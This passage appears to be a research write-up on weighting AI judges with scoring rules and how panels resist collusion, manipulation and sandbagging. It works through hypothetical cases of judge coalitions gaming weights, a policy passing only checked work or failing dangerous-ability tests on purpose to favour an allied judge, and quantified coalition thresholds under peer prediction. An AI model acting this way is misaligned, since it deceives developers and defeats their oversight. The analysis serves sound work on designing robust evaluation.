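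Before each round, their mechanism runs a new lottery over all past results. For each result, it picks one judge at random and gives that judge a penalty point with probability ½ + ¼ × (its loss on that result). The judge with the fewest points makes the next forecast, and a judge's weight is its chance of being selected. In any future round, that chance is a linear function of the judge's loss on each past result, so the judge does best by reporting honestly every time.

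The regret grows roughly with √(TN) for N judges, compared with √(T ln N) for the weighted-score update. Leaving aside constants and a logarithmic factor, the regret is about twice as large for ten judges and nearly five times as large for a hundred. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that any exactly honest mechanism for such experts must incur this extra regret, but they have not proved it.

They also assume that each judge believes the results and the other judges' reports are independent across rounds. This is hard to reconcile with a judge that grades the same policy repeatedly, since each verified result should change what the judge expects of the next one.

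### What a coalition gains by averaging

None of these guarantees covers judges that choose their reports together. The three forecasters in the rain example, with beliefs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, raise their total score by 0.28 in either outcome if they all report their average, 0.6. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, calculates that any shared report between 0.546 and 0.637 also guarantees them a higher total.

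*Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* extends this result to schemes in which one player's gain is another's loss, including the wagering mechanism behind the weighted-score update. A coalition that holds a share W of the stakes keeps a fraction 1 − W of the surplus, because the rest would have to come from its own members.

To convert the surplus into weight, we first rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1. This reduces the gain from 0.28 to 0.14, which is how much the joint report lowers the three judges' total loss. If they belong to a panel of five judges with weight 0.2 each, their weighted loss falls by 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.028. They hold 60% of the weight, so they keep 40% of that reduction, or 0.0112. Their combined weight after the round is therefore 0.0112η higher than with honest reports, whether or not the event happens. The two outsiders' combined weight is lower by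 the same amount.

With η = 0.04, about the value derived from the regret bound for 1,000 rounds, the coalition gains less than 0.05 percentage points of weight in the first round, but the gains compound. If its three members would have kept 60% of the weight by reporting honestly, and they disagree this much in every round, they have about 91% after 1,000 rounds.

In a large panel of similar judges, a coalition gains most when it holds half the weight and gains nothing when it includes every judge. The gain comes from disagreement among its members, so copies of one model that always reach the same forecast gain nothing this way. The danger therefore comes from judges that reach different forecasts but share an aim.

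Forecasters can share money afterwards, but judges cannot transfer weight to one another. They may not need to if they all favour the same policy, since it benefits from their combined weight. The judges also don't have to know about the scheme. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* points out that an intermediary, such as a website that collects forecasts, could submit the average forecast on everyone's behalf and keep the profit. A company that supplied three of the five judges could do the same.

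This collusion may not do any harm in the round itself. The three judges contribute 0.2 × (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9) = 0.36 to the combined forecast if they are honest and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if they collude. The averaged forecast is also better than most of them would have made alone. But the developer can no longer tell the good judges from the bad ones, which gives a coalition room for favouritism.

Suppose the policy's answer has a 0.6 chance of being correct. If three judges honestly report 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, their total expected squared error is 0.14 higher than if they had all reported 0.6. If they pool their beliefs and all report 0.8, it is only 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 higher. On average they end up with slightly more weight than if they had been honest, and the combined forecast is 0.2 too favourable to the policy.

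A lone judge that keeps doing this eventually loses most of its weight. At the same learning rate, a judge that would otherwise keep 20% of the weight has only about 5% left after 1,000 rounds if it overstates a well-founded forecast by 0.2 in every round. But in any one round, the same exaggeration lowers its weight by less than 0.03 percentage points. A judge whose goals include the policy's approval as well as its own weight might accept that loss, particularly if it exaggerates only on the answers that matter most.

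### Payments that rule out a sure profit

Scoring each forecaster separately always allows this kind of collusion, so later work makes each forecaster's payment also depend on the others' reports. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, found a strictly proper payment rule that prevents arbitrage as long as every report stays at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. The rule is hard to use because payments can reach the order of 10¹³ with five forecasters and reports between 0.1 and 0.9. Scaling them down to a sensible size leaves forecasters whose average report is near 0.5 with almost nothing at stake.

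They also propose a milder rule that works for all reports. It rewards each forecaster for being on the right side of 0.5 and adds the score of the median report. No coalition can guarantee itself a gain, but many misreports don't reduce a forecaster's reward, since moving a report from 0.6 to 0.9 may not change the median.

Neyman and Roughgarden then showed that a strictly proper rule can prevent arbitrage without restricting the reports. With m forecasters, each one receives

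own score − (m − 1)² × (score of the others' average report) + αq.

The scores are quadratic, and q is the probability of the actual outcome in the others' average report. The constant α must be negative or at least 2(m − 1)²n, where n is the number of possible outcomes.

Each forecaster controls only the first term, so reporting honestly is still the best individual strategy. The second term makes a coalition's total depend only on the sum of its members' reports. Without the α term, the three forecasters in the rain example receive a total of −6.12 if it rains and −2.52 if it doesn't, whether they report honestly or all say 60%. With the α term, any change in the sum lowers the coalition's total under at least one outcome.

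That rules out a sure profit, but a coalition can still profit on average. Suppose three forecasters all believe an event has a 0.5 chance of happening. Honest reports earn each of them −1.5 + α/2 whatever happens. If they all claim to be certain of the event, each earns −3 + α if it happens and 3 if it doesn't, an average of α/2. The lie is worth 1.5 points each, and with five forecasters it would be worth 7.5. Judges that grade thousands of items can treat an average gain as nearly certain.

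Neyman gives a worse case, in which every forecaster is sure of the result. If three judges all know that a program will pass its tests, but all say that it will certainly fail, each receives 3. If they all told the truth, each would receive −3 + α. When α is only slightly negative, the judges could hardly do worse than by all telling the truth. This happens because the second term penalizes each judge for the others' accuracy, with a weight of 4 in a panel of three and 16 in a panel of five.

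The lie is not an equilibrium, because any one judge could earn two more points by telling the truth while the others lied. The coalition therefore has to hold its members to the plan, which might be difficult for models from separate companies but not for copies of one model with a shared reward.

### Random opponents

Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, tries to remove these average gains by randomising. One version pairs the forecasters at random after they report and pays each its own quadratic score minus its partner's. The other arranges them in a random ring and pays each its own score minus that of the forecaster before it. A forecaster acting alone still does best by reporting honestly, since it cannot affect the score subtracted from its own.

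This removes the joint lies that Neyman and Roughgarden's rule allows. The payments to the whole panel always add up to zero, so the panel gains nothing in total if everyone lies. A smaller coalition whose members share a belief also does best, on average, by reporting that belief.

A coalition that makes up part of the panel and whose members disagree can gain on average, although Edwards concludes that no coalition can. The proof for pairs considers only the two forecasters within a pair, and the proof for rings considers only coalitions whose members sit next to each other. A coalition that settles its reports before the arrangement is drawn has to consider every possible arrangement. On average over these arrangements, a forecaster in the ring receives its own score minus the average score of the others. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* had already shown that competitive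 schemes of this kind are open to arbitrage.

In a ring of five, the three forecasters with beliefs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 still gain by each reporting 0.6. They gain 0.14 points on average over the draws, half of their surplus of 0.28, whether or not the event happens. They can lose points in an unlucky draw, but that matters little over many rounds. Neyman asked whether any proper rule can prevent average gains altogether, and the question still seems to be open.

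### Whether these payments can serve as weights

Judge weights have to add up to 1, whereas money to pay judges can come from outside the panel. Mortazavi and colleagues observe that if a learner sets each round's weights from the current weights, reports and result, it can keep judges honest only if the update is an honest wagering mechanism whose payments are never negative and always add up to the total staked. The weighted-score update meets these conditions. The random ring can also meet them if the developer adds a small enough multiple of each payment to the judge's current weight. Under both, a coalition can still profit by averaging its members' reports.

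Neyman and Roughgarden's payments can't serve as judge weights as they stand, because they can be negative and their total depends on the outcome. With α = −1, the total for the three forecasters is −7.92 if it rains and −3.72 if it doesn't. Adding a constant to each payment would make them all positive, but the total would still vary with the outcome. Dividing each payment by the total would bring back the distortion that made a judge report 0.58 instead of 0.5.

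The payments can also rank judges in the wrong order. For three forecasters and two outcomes, the smallest positive α allowed is 16. If it rains, that α pays 8.2 to the forecaster who gave rain a 40% chance and 6.6 to the one who gave it 90%. Each forecaster still does best by reporting honestly, because the difference comes from the terms that depend on the other forecasters. But a developer who used these payments as weights would give more influence to the worse forecast. A negative α avoids this problem.

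A developer could keep the total at 1 by holding some weight in reserve, for example for a trusted human grader. Each judge's weight would be a starting share plus a multiple of its payment, and the reserve would absorb the remainder. Each judge would still have reason to forecast honestly, because its weight would rise linearly with its payment, and no coalition could raise its combined weight under every outcome. But the multiple would have to be very small. In a panel of five, the others' average can move a judge's payment by up to 32 points, while the judge's own forecast can move it by only 2. The weights would then be a poor guide to which judge was accurate, and a coalition could still gain on average by lying together.

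## When the graded model can influence the results that credit its judge

The weight updates that keep a lone judge honest assume that neither the judge nor its allies can change the result it forecasts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) finds this assumption stated in a 1956 paper by McCarthy and notes that most later work relies on it. The assumption is reasonable for forecasts of rain, because forecasters can't change the weather. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) points out that when participants do have influence, a proper scoring rule no longer guarantees honesty, even from a forecaster that considers only its next payment.

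The assumption fails in two ways with AI judges. First, the judge forecasts how a policy's work will turn out, and the policy can do well or badly on purpose. Second, the verdict can determine which results anyone observes, because developers often don't test work that the judges have rejected.

### Doing well on the work that gets checked

In a hypothetical example, two judges, one sympathetic and one critical, start with half the weight each and forecast whether a policy's programs will pass their tests. The sympathetic judge gives every program a 95% chance of passing, and the critical judge gives every program a 70% chance. After each check, the developer multiplies each judge's weight by exp(−loss), where the loss is the squared forecast error, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

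| | Sympathetic judge (95%) | Critical judge (70%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if the program passes | 0.0025 | 0.09 | 0.0875 |
| Loss if it fails | 0.9025 | 0.49 | 0.4125 |

Each success multiplies the ratio of the sympathetic judge's weight to the critical judge's by exp(0.0875), or about 1.09. After 50 checked successes the ratio is exp(4.375), about 79, so the sympathetic judge holds 98.8% of the weight. The weighted-score update moves weight in the same direction but more slowly. With η = 0.04, it takes about 1,250 successes to reach the same ratio.

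A failure undoes nearly five successes. If a share q of the checked programs pass, the sympathetic judge gains on average when

0.0875q > 0.4125(1 − q),

which means that q must exceed 0.825. This is the midpoint of the two forecasts, because squared error favours whichever forecast is closer to the actual success rate. When the developer picks programs to check at random, the success rate on checked programs should match the rate on all of them, so the policy must really perform that well. If it passes only 70% of the time, its ally has about 4% of the weight left after 50 checks.

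Random checks still leave some room for favouritism. If the policy passes 83% of the time, the sympathetic judge's forecast of 95% is 12 points too high, but the judge still gains weight because the critical judge's forecast is 13 points too low. If the sympathetic judge had forecast 80%, the policy would only need to pass more than 75% of the time. But if the critical judge's forecast is exactly right, a sympathetic judge can gain on it under random checks only by luck.

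A policy that can identify which programs the developer will check doesn't need to perform well overall. Suppose it writes 500 programs and the developer checks 50. If it passes all 50 and only 300 of the other 450, its overall success rate is 70%, as the critical judge forecast, yet that judge ends up with 1.2% of the weight. The policy doesn't have to identify every check. If it always passes when it identifies a check and passes 65% of the time otherwise, identifying half of the checks is enough to reach the threshold.

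Even without recognising any checks, the policy could choose when to do good work. It could pass everything until its ally has 98.8% of the weight, then let its success rate fall to 70%. The ally would stay ahead for about 70 more checks, or 700 programs if the developer checks one in ten. The policy would still have to do real work to give its ally that weight, passing 82.5% of the full 120 checks, but its worst work would come while the ally controls the verdict. The policy would have to tell checked programs from unchecked ones to gain a lasting advantage at a lower success rate.

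A policy that wants a low score, for example in a test of whether it has a dangerous ability, can shift weight to a judge that predicts failure by failing on purpose. If one judge forecasts a 5% chance that the policy will complete a task and another forecasts 30%, then 50 deliberate failures give the first judge 98.8% of the weight. Random checks don't prevent this, because the policy can fail every time without giving up anything it wants. The favoured judge's forecasts accurately predict what the policy will do, but they are misleading about what it can do.

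### Work that nobody tests

Suppose instead that the developer tests a program only if the panel's average forecast is at least 60%. Half the programs are easy, with a 95% chance of passing, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. The critical judge forecasts each program's true chance, and the sympathetic judge forecasts 95% for everything. With equal weights, the average for a hard program is 57.5%, so the developer rejects it without testing it. Only easy programs are tested, and both judges forecast 95% for those, so their weights stay equal no matter how many programs are tested.

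This protection ends once the sympathetic judge has enough weight to decide the verdict. When its weight is just over 53%, hard programs start to be accepted, and the first failure cuts that weight to about a third. A developer who tests accepted work will therefore catch overrating, at least if the policy can't do its best only on the tests.

Underrating is harder to catch. If a rival policy's program has a 90% chance of passing, and an honest judge forecasts this while a hostile one forecasts 10%, the average is 50% and nobody tests the program. The hostile judge loses no weight because there is no test result to show that its forecast was wrong. A coalition could use this to keep a competitor's work out of the training data.

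### Scoring forecasts that steer a decision

Economists have studied this kind of selection since Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. In a decision market, experts forecast the result of each option, the decision maker picks one, and only that option produces a result. Hanson suggested scoring the forecasts for the chosen option and voiding the rest. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this rewards experts for steering the choice. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) retells their example.

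Suppose a judge forecasts whether two programs will pass their tests, and the developer adopts the one with the better forecast. The first program has a 50% chance of passing and the second has 25%. Under the quadratic rule from the rain example, an honest judge expects a score of 0.50. If the judge claims that the first program has only a 20% chance, the developer adopts the second, whose result is easier to predict, and the judge expects 0.625. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike avoids this problem for a single expert if the decision maker always takes the best-looking option.

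Comparing experts with one another can give them a different motive to misreport. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a company will invest in solar or wind power, and the market puts their chances of profit at 2/3 and 2/5. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a 1/3 chance. The company pays experts for improving on the previous forecast. If this expert is honest, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because they haven't improved the wind forecast. If the expert is honest about solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. A judge that gains weight by beating other judges similarly has an incentive to get the developer to test whatever the others are wrong about.

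Chen and colleagues address this by giving every option some chance of selection and dividing the score by that chance. They compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. If any question might be marked, and a rarely marked question counts for proportionally more, students have no reason to neglect any of them. An expert that considers only its current forecast then does best by being honest about every option. For a market of several experts, they proved that honest forecasts require every option to have some chance of selection, since an expert has no reason to be accurate about an option that nobody will try.

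Random selection means that the decision maker must sometimes take an option it believes to be bad. This may do less harm with judges, because a developer can often run a rejected program in isolation without adopting it. But when the result appears only after deployment, the developer has to deploy some bad work. Rare tests also make the scores erratic. If rejected work has a 2% chance of being tested, each loss found by a test is multiplied by 50, and η must then be at most 0.02 to guarantee that the weighted-score update keeps every weight positive. Random selection also does not stop a policy from doing its best on whatever it recognises as a test.

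*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids the random choice by scoring forecasts of a proxy that can be observed whichever option the decision maker takes. A developer might ask judges to forecast the result of a quick automated check that runs on every program, accepted or not. The judges are then scored only on the proxy, so the method works only as well as the check predicts the result that matters, and a policy could learn to pass the check without achieving that result.

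Another approach gives the expert a stake in the result. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer find that payments make an expert recommend the best option and forecast its result honestly only if they amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision maker's project. The expert then wants the project to do well, and the price at which it stops buying shares reveals what it expects the project to be worth.

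The decision maker has to give up everything else the expert knows about the recommended option, such as the chance of one particular failure, because any reward for getting such details right would encourage the expert to recommend predictable options over good ones. The decision maker also needs a number for how good each outcome is. With several experts, Oesterheld and Conitzer add that none should be able to profit from a project going badly by selling shares short. Judge weights can't satisfy that condition because they add up to 1. If a policy's success raises one judge's weight, it lowers the others' combined weight, so at least one of them is better off when the policy fails.

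*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) considers sabotage by forecasters who can influence the event they predict, such as employees betting on whether their company's product will launch on time. Payments can be designed so that no forecaster gains by doing harm, but with n forecasters they cost, in the worst case, on the order of n times as much as payments without that protection. A developer who rewards judges with weight has a fixed total to distribute, so the developer would probably have to make each judge's stake much smaller instead.

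Most of this work assumes that experts care only about their payment, but a judge sympathetic to the graded model also cares about the verdict. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) restores honesty in that case by compensating the expert whenever the decision goes against its interests. It assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event being forecast. With judge weights, the remedy would also backfire, because the developer would have to give a sympathetic judge more influence each time the panel rejected work by the model that judge favors. The size of the judge's stake matters too, and the developer may not know it. Such uncertainty also causes problems between forecasters. Chen, Gao and colleagues found in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (2011) that traders cannot establish trust when one of them may or may not have a large outside stake.

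### Competition between forecasters

Hudson found a way for the decision maker to take the best option. At least two experts forecast each option, and each receives its own score minus the average score of the others. Steering the choice towards a predictable option no longer benefits an expert, because everyone's own score rises equally and the differences stay the same. The decision maker judges each option by the most favourable forecast it received. In every equilibrium, the decision maker picks the option it would prefer if it knew the truth, and all the experts are honest about that option. Hudson also proved that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules like this one can achieve this.

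In a simulation with eight options and eight possible outcomes, Hudson trained models in a way that let them learn to influence the decision. Under ordinary scoring, their forecasts across all the options improved at first and then became much less accurate, while the decision maker's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum scoring, both the forecasts and the decision maker's results kept improving.

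The weighted-score update has this zero-sum form, since a judge gains weight only by doing better than the weighted average. But Hudson's proof assumes that all the experts have the same information. The expert in the solar and wind example also received only the difference between two scores, but it could still steer the decision because it had information that the market lacked. The sympathetic judge in the 95% and 70% example gains for a similar reason. If it alone expects the policy to do its best on checked work, it can predict the policy's successes better than the other judge can.

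*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) uses competition between models to choose which outcomes a decision maker should look at. One model proposes a short list of outcomes, and a second may split them into finer ones. If the added detail changes the decision, the second model gains points and the first loses the same number. In equilibrium, the first model includes every detail that would change the decision, so the second has nothing to add. The paper uses this method to have language models choose a few unit tests that let a weaker judge tell which of two pieces of code is better.

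A developer could use this to stop a policy's ally from picking only tests the policy will pass. Hudson and colleagues make the two scores add up to zero to prevent collusion, so two allies can neither raise nor lower their combined score. If both want the policy approved, they can still keep quiet about a test it would fail, because doing so doesn't reduce that combined score.

### Forecasts that help themselves come true

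A forecast can affect the result it predicts even when no one uses it to decide what to test. Machine learning researchers call this performative prediction, and a standard example is a forecast of a bank run that prompts customers to withdraw their money. This could happen with judges if the policy sees the forecast and works harder on whatever its allied judge has praised.

Suppose a policy's chance of success rises by three points for every ten points the judge adds to its forecast, and a forecast of 70% would be exactly right. Under the quadratic rule, the judge does best by forecasting 85%. The policy's chance of success is then 74.5%, so the forecast is more than ten points too high. Yet the judge's expected score rises from 0.58 to about 0.60, because an outcome is easier to predict when its probability is further from 50%. If the policy matched its success rate exactly to the judge's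 forecast, every forecast would be correct, and the judge would score best by forecasting 0% or 100%.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a forecast can influence the outcome, every strictly proper scoring rule has situations where the best report is inaccurate even though an accurate one exists. Under mild assumptions, the best report is almost never accurate. In 948 simulated random cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

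When there are only two outcomes, such as pass and fail, and the forecaster's influence has a known limit, Oesterheld and colleagues can make the error as small as they like by choosing the right scoring rule. However, the stakes then become very uneven. A human expert might stand to lose millions of dollars for an error near a forecast of 2/3 but only a few cents for the same error near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also studies two outcomes, in a model that includes audits, and constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate.

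Developers can instead change how they train the judge. If each training step treats the results as given and only moves the forecast closer to them, under suitable conditions the judge settles on a self-fulfilling forecast. There may be several. In the bank run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-fulfilling. Which one the judge reaches depends on where training started, but at least the judge isn't choosing among them to raise its score.

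Weighting the judges may undo some of that protection. Hudson warns that competition between models can favour those that influence results, even if no training step directly rewards that influence. A panel that gives more weight to accurate judges is such a competition. A judge whose praise happens to make its ally perform better will gain weight, even if it never learned to influence results.

### Whether models recognise tests

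The loop in the first example requires a policy to notice when a developer is checking its work and perform differently when it does. Experiments have mostly looked for the opposite pattern, called sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability during a test. According to *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), earlier studies found that frontier models can underperform on chosen tests when told to, and that some have done so strategically without instructions.

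*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) searched for surrounding text that would make models more aware of being evaluated, and found that greater awareness led to more strategic underperformance. On coding tasks, however, models stated in their reasoning that they intended to underperform but still wrote correct programs, perhaps because code has to be valid to run at all. This is mildly reassuring about judges that forecast test results, although a policy could save its best effort for the tests without deliberately writing broken code.

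Small models are clumsier at deliberately doing badly. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, those told to do badly on multiple-choice questions favoured certain answer positions instead of working out the right answer and avoiding it. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) suggests that such a pattern could reveal deliberate underperformance even if the model's accuracy looked normal.

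These experiments suggest that the necessary abilities exist, at least in part. They did not involve judges whose weight depended on the results, and no study found so far shows a policy doing well or badly on purpose to promote a judge.

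## Scoring judges against one another: peer prediction

Verified results are often unavailable, because nobody can check some kinds of work and developers may never test the work that judges reject. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, describe the same problem in an admissions committee, where a member with a veto can always make the outcome match her rating by giving the applicant a low one. They propose scoring each rater against another rater instead of the outcome, a method they call peer prediction.

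### Turning a report into a forecast

Rewarding agreement, the obvious way to score judges against one another, discourages them from reporting unusual impressions. Suppose half of a policy's programs are good and half are bad. Each judge forms a private impression, which is "pass" for 85% of good programs and 45% of bad ones. (Miller and colleagues use these numbers for product reviews.) A judge with the impression "fail" thinks the program is probably bad, but still expects another judge to say "pass" with probability 0.54, because judges pass nearly half of bad programs. If the developer rewards agreement, this judge can expect a higher score by saying "pass".

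Peer prediction asks for the same report but scores it differently. The developer calculates that another judge would say "pass" with probability 0.71 after a "pass" report and 0.54 after a "fail" report. The developer treats this probability as the judge's forecast of one other judge's report, and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. Miller and colleagues use the logarithmic rule as an example. Under this rule, the score is the natural logarithm of the forecast probability of the report the other judge actually made. All scores are then negative, and those closer to zero are better. The judge with the "fail" impression expects a score of −0.69 if it reports "fail" and −0.75 if it reports "pass".

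Because the scoring rule is proper, a judge gets its highest expected score by reporting honestly. A judge with a "fail" impression believes that the other judge will say "pass" with probability 0.54, and reporting "fail" submits that forecast. This holds only if the other judge is honest, since otherwise 0.54 is the wrong probability. Honest reporting by everyone is therefore an equilibrium, but honesty isn't guaranteed to be a judge's best choice if the others are dishonest. It is the best choice whatever the others do when a developer scores a judge's forecasts against results that the judge can't affect.

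The method also assumes that the developer knows all these probabilities and that the judges are equally perceptive. (Later methods, such as the Bayesian truth serum, get the missing probabilities from the judges themselves.) A judge that is more perceptive than the others can score lower by being honest. In the example, reporting "fail" scores better only if the judge expects fewer than about 63% of its peers to say "pass". A judge that finds a subtle bug and expects most of the others to miss it would score better by approving the program.

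Peer scores can serve as judge weights if the gains and losses cancel. Miller and colleagues make them cancel by paying each rater its own score minus another rater's score, which the first rater cannot influence. This requires at least three raters.

### Why everyone saying "pass" is also an equilibrium

Suppose all the other judges in the example always say "pass". A judge then scores −0.34 by saying "pass" and −0.62 by saying "fail", regardless of its own impression, so it does best to say "pass" too. Always saying "pass" is therefore an equilibrium, and it gives judges a higher score than honesty, which averages −0.63. Always saying "fail" is also an equilibrium, but with a lower score of −0.77.

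Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, proved that when there are two possible reports and the developer uses a strictly proper scoring rule, peer prediction has between seven and nine equilibria. These always include the two in which everyone gives the same fixed report. In one of their examples, a restaurant satisfies between 40% and 80% of its customers, and the quadratic rule scores their reviews. If the other customers are honest, a customer scores only about 0.006 more by being honest than by lying. If everyone always claims to be satisfied, each scores 0.715, which is about 0.19 above the honest average and makes the gain from coordinating about thirty times the gain from being honest.

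### How large a coalition has to be

A whole panel may fail to coordinate, so it matters how many judges must collude before they profit. Han, Tao and colleagues (2025) calculated this number in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* for a version of peer prediction in which each participant's score is averaged over comparisons with all the others.

In their example, 100 participants, here called judges, each form an impression of "high" or "low". The chance of a "high" impression is 2/3. A judge with a "high" impression expects another judge to share it with probability 0.8. For a "low" impression, that probability is 0.6. The quadratic rule from the rain example then gives these scores for one comparison.

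| Judge's report | Other judge says "high" | Other judge says "low" |
|---|---|---|
| "High" | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| "Low" | 0.28 | 0.68 |

If everyone is honest, a judge's expected score is 0.68 when its impression is "high" and 0.52 when its impression is "low", for an average of 0.627. Suppose the members of a coalition agree always to say "high". Each member then scores 0.92 in every comparison with another member. Against an honest judge, it scores 0.92 two thirds of the time and −0.28 otherwise, for an average of 0.52. Compared with being honest, a member therefore gains an average of 0.293 in each comparison with a fellow member and loses an average of 0.107 in each comparison with an honest judge.

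With 27 members, the coalition averages 0.625 per member, just below the honest score of 0.627. With 28, the average is 0.629, so the coalition gains, and with 40 it is about 0.68. Han and colleagues give the minimum size as 27 when they discuss the example, but the inequality in their theorem requires 28.

The general formula has two ingredients. Let L be the amount that a judge with a "low" impression expects to lose by saying "high" when everyone else is honest, which is 0.32 here. Let D be the difference between the two scores for saying "high", which is 0.92 − (−0.28) = 1.2. Among n judges, the largest coalition that cannot profit by always saying "high" has

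⌊(n − 1) × L / D⌋ + 1

members, where the brackets mean rounding down. In the example this is ⌊26.4⌋ + 1 = 27. If D is zero or negative, no coalition can profit this way. The same formula with the two reports swapped covers coalitions that always say "low", and the smaller of the two limits applies. Han and colleagues proved that no other joint strategy lets a smaller coalition profit.

These colluders care about their average score over many items. More cautious colluders would join only if the plan never lowered their expected score, even after they had formed an impression of an item. A member with a "low" impression loses more than average by saying "high", so a coalition of cautious colluders needs 45 members. At that size, a member with a "low" impression breaks even and one with a "high" impression gains.

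Under the same scores, once 34 judges always say "high", an honest judge with a "low" impression would also score higher by saying "high", so the rest of a self-interested panel may follow. A judge's weight depends on how it scores relative to the others. A coalition that always says "high" is easy to predict, so honest judges also score better when they are compared with its members. The coalition needs 35 members before they outscore the honest judges and take weight from them.

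| What the coalition achieves | Members needed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Higher average scores from always saying "high" | 28 |
| Other self-interested judges do better to say "high" too | 34 |
| Higher scores than the honest judges | 35 |
| No expected loss for any member, whatever its impression | 45 |
| Higher average scores from always saying "low" | 81 |

AI panels are usually much smaller than this. With the same probabilities, a coalition of three judges out of five can profit, or two out of four. The thresholds also depend heavily on how much judges' impressions have in common. If a judge's impression is a poor guide to what other judges think, L is small and so is the coalition required. With the probabilities from the program example and the quadratic rule, nine judges out of 100 would be enough. Peer prediction is therefore weakest on work that is hard to grade, where developers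 are most likely to lack ground truth.

The choice of scoring rule makes less difference. In Han and colleagues' example, the logarithmic rule raises the number needed from 28 to 29.

All these thresholds assume that judges try only to maximize their own scores. A judge that also tries to get the policy approved might join a smaller coalition even though this lowers its score. If 20 of the 100 judges always say "high", each loses only about 0.03 points per item. A stricter standard, from earlier work by Schoenebeck and others that Han and colleagues cite, fits such judges better. It requires a mechanism to withstand an adversary that controls a fixed share of the participants and need not try to maximize its own score.

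### Paying less for unanimity

Colluders profit by agreeing, so a developer could pay less for complete agreement, but this conflicts with keeping costs down. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) proves that the cheapest payments that make honesty an equilibrium reward a report only when everyone else agrees with it, which a coalition can arrange.

An alternative is to reward a judge when all but one of the other judges agree with its report. With four judges, one that says "pass" earns a reward if exactly two of the other three also say "pass", and the same rule applies to "fail". Honest judges often collect these rewards because their impressions are noisy and they sometimes disagree. If all the judges say "pass", none of them earns anything, and a small bonus for a lone dissenter gives each one a reason to say "fail" instead. The method requires at least four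 reports.

How well such payments work depends on who colludes, whether the colluders can follow different strategies, and whether they can share their rewards.

| Colluders | What they can do | What the payments can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Agree in advance on one strategy for all | Honesty is the only equilibrium in which all use the same fixed strategy |
| Everyone | Agree in advance on a different strategy for each | Dishonest equilibria remain, but each leaves some colluder worse off than honesty would |
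| Everyone | Share rewards | Nothing |
| Some, while the rest are honest | Use different strategies but not share rewards | Honesty is the only equilibrium among the colluders |
| All but one, under a single controller | Share impressions and rewards | Honesty earns the group the most, but the payments can be very large |

Copies of one AI model with a shared reward resemble participants controlled by a single party. If the whole panel consists of such copies, no payment scheme can deter collusion. If one judge is independent and honest, payments that deter the rest exist in principle, but they may be larger than the developer can provide. Using judge weights as the payment makes this harder because the weights have a fixed total, so the developer can't simply make the payments larger.

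Jurca and Faltings also studied payments that make honesty a colluder's best choice whatever the other colluders report. They proved that no such payments exist once more than half of the participants collude. They then computed the cheapest such payments for 5,000 randomly generated problems with 5 to 25 reports. Resisting collusion cost almost nothing extra as long as fewer than a third of the participants colluded, but the cost rose exponentially above that. They found payments that resisted a coalition of half the participants in more than 95% of the problems. These calculations assume that colluders cannot share rewards and that the developer knows how many participants collude.

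Kong and colleagues keep the simpler structure of peer prediction and add a penalty, which a participant pays whenever all the *other* participants give the same report. A participant's own report doesn't affect whether they pay, so the penalty doesn't change their best strategy, but it makes the two equilibria in which everyone always gives the same report much less profitable. With a carefully chosen scoring rule, the penalty makes honesty the best-paid equilibrium for almost any set of probabilities, provided there are enough participants. If there are too few, honest participants will often agree by chance and pay the penalty too. In one example, where the chance of a positive impression lies between 50% and 90%, 30 participants are enough. With only two participants, no version of the method can make honesty the best-paid equilibrium.

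The guarantee compares equilibria, so it does not cover a coalition that can hold its members to a plan. If two judges always say "fail" and all the others always say "pass", no judge's peers are unanimous, so the penalty never applies. The two dissenters score badly, but that wouldn't matter if the judges were copies of one model with a shared reward. The penalty also has little effect on judge weights. When the whole panel agrees, every judge receives the same penalty, so each judge's share of the total weight stays the same.

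### Comparing agreement across items

Judges that always say "pass" agree with one another whether they are grading the same program or different ones. Multi-task peer prediction uses this to distinguish informative agreement from uninformative agreement. A simple version, due to Dasgupta and Ghosh, rewards two judges for agreeing on the same item and subtracts their rate of agreement on different items.

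In the example of Han and colleagues, two honest judges agree about the same item 73.3% of the time. Their reports on two unrelated items match 55.6% of the time because "high" is common. Their score is the difference, 0.178 points. Two judges that always say "high" agree 100% of the time in both cases and score zero. A coalition that relies on a fixed report therefore scores zero against both its own members and honest judges, however large it is.

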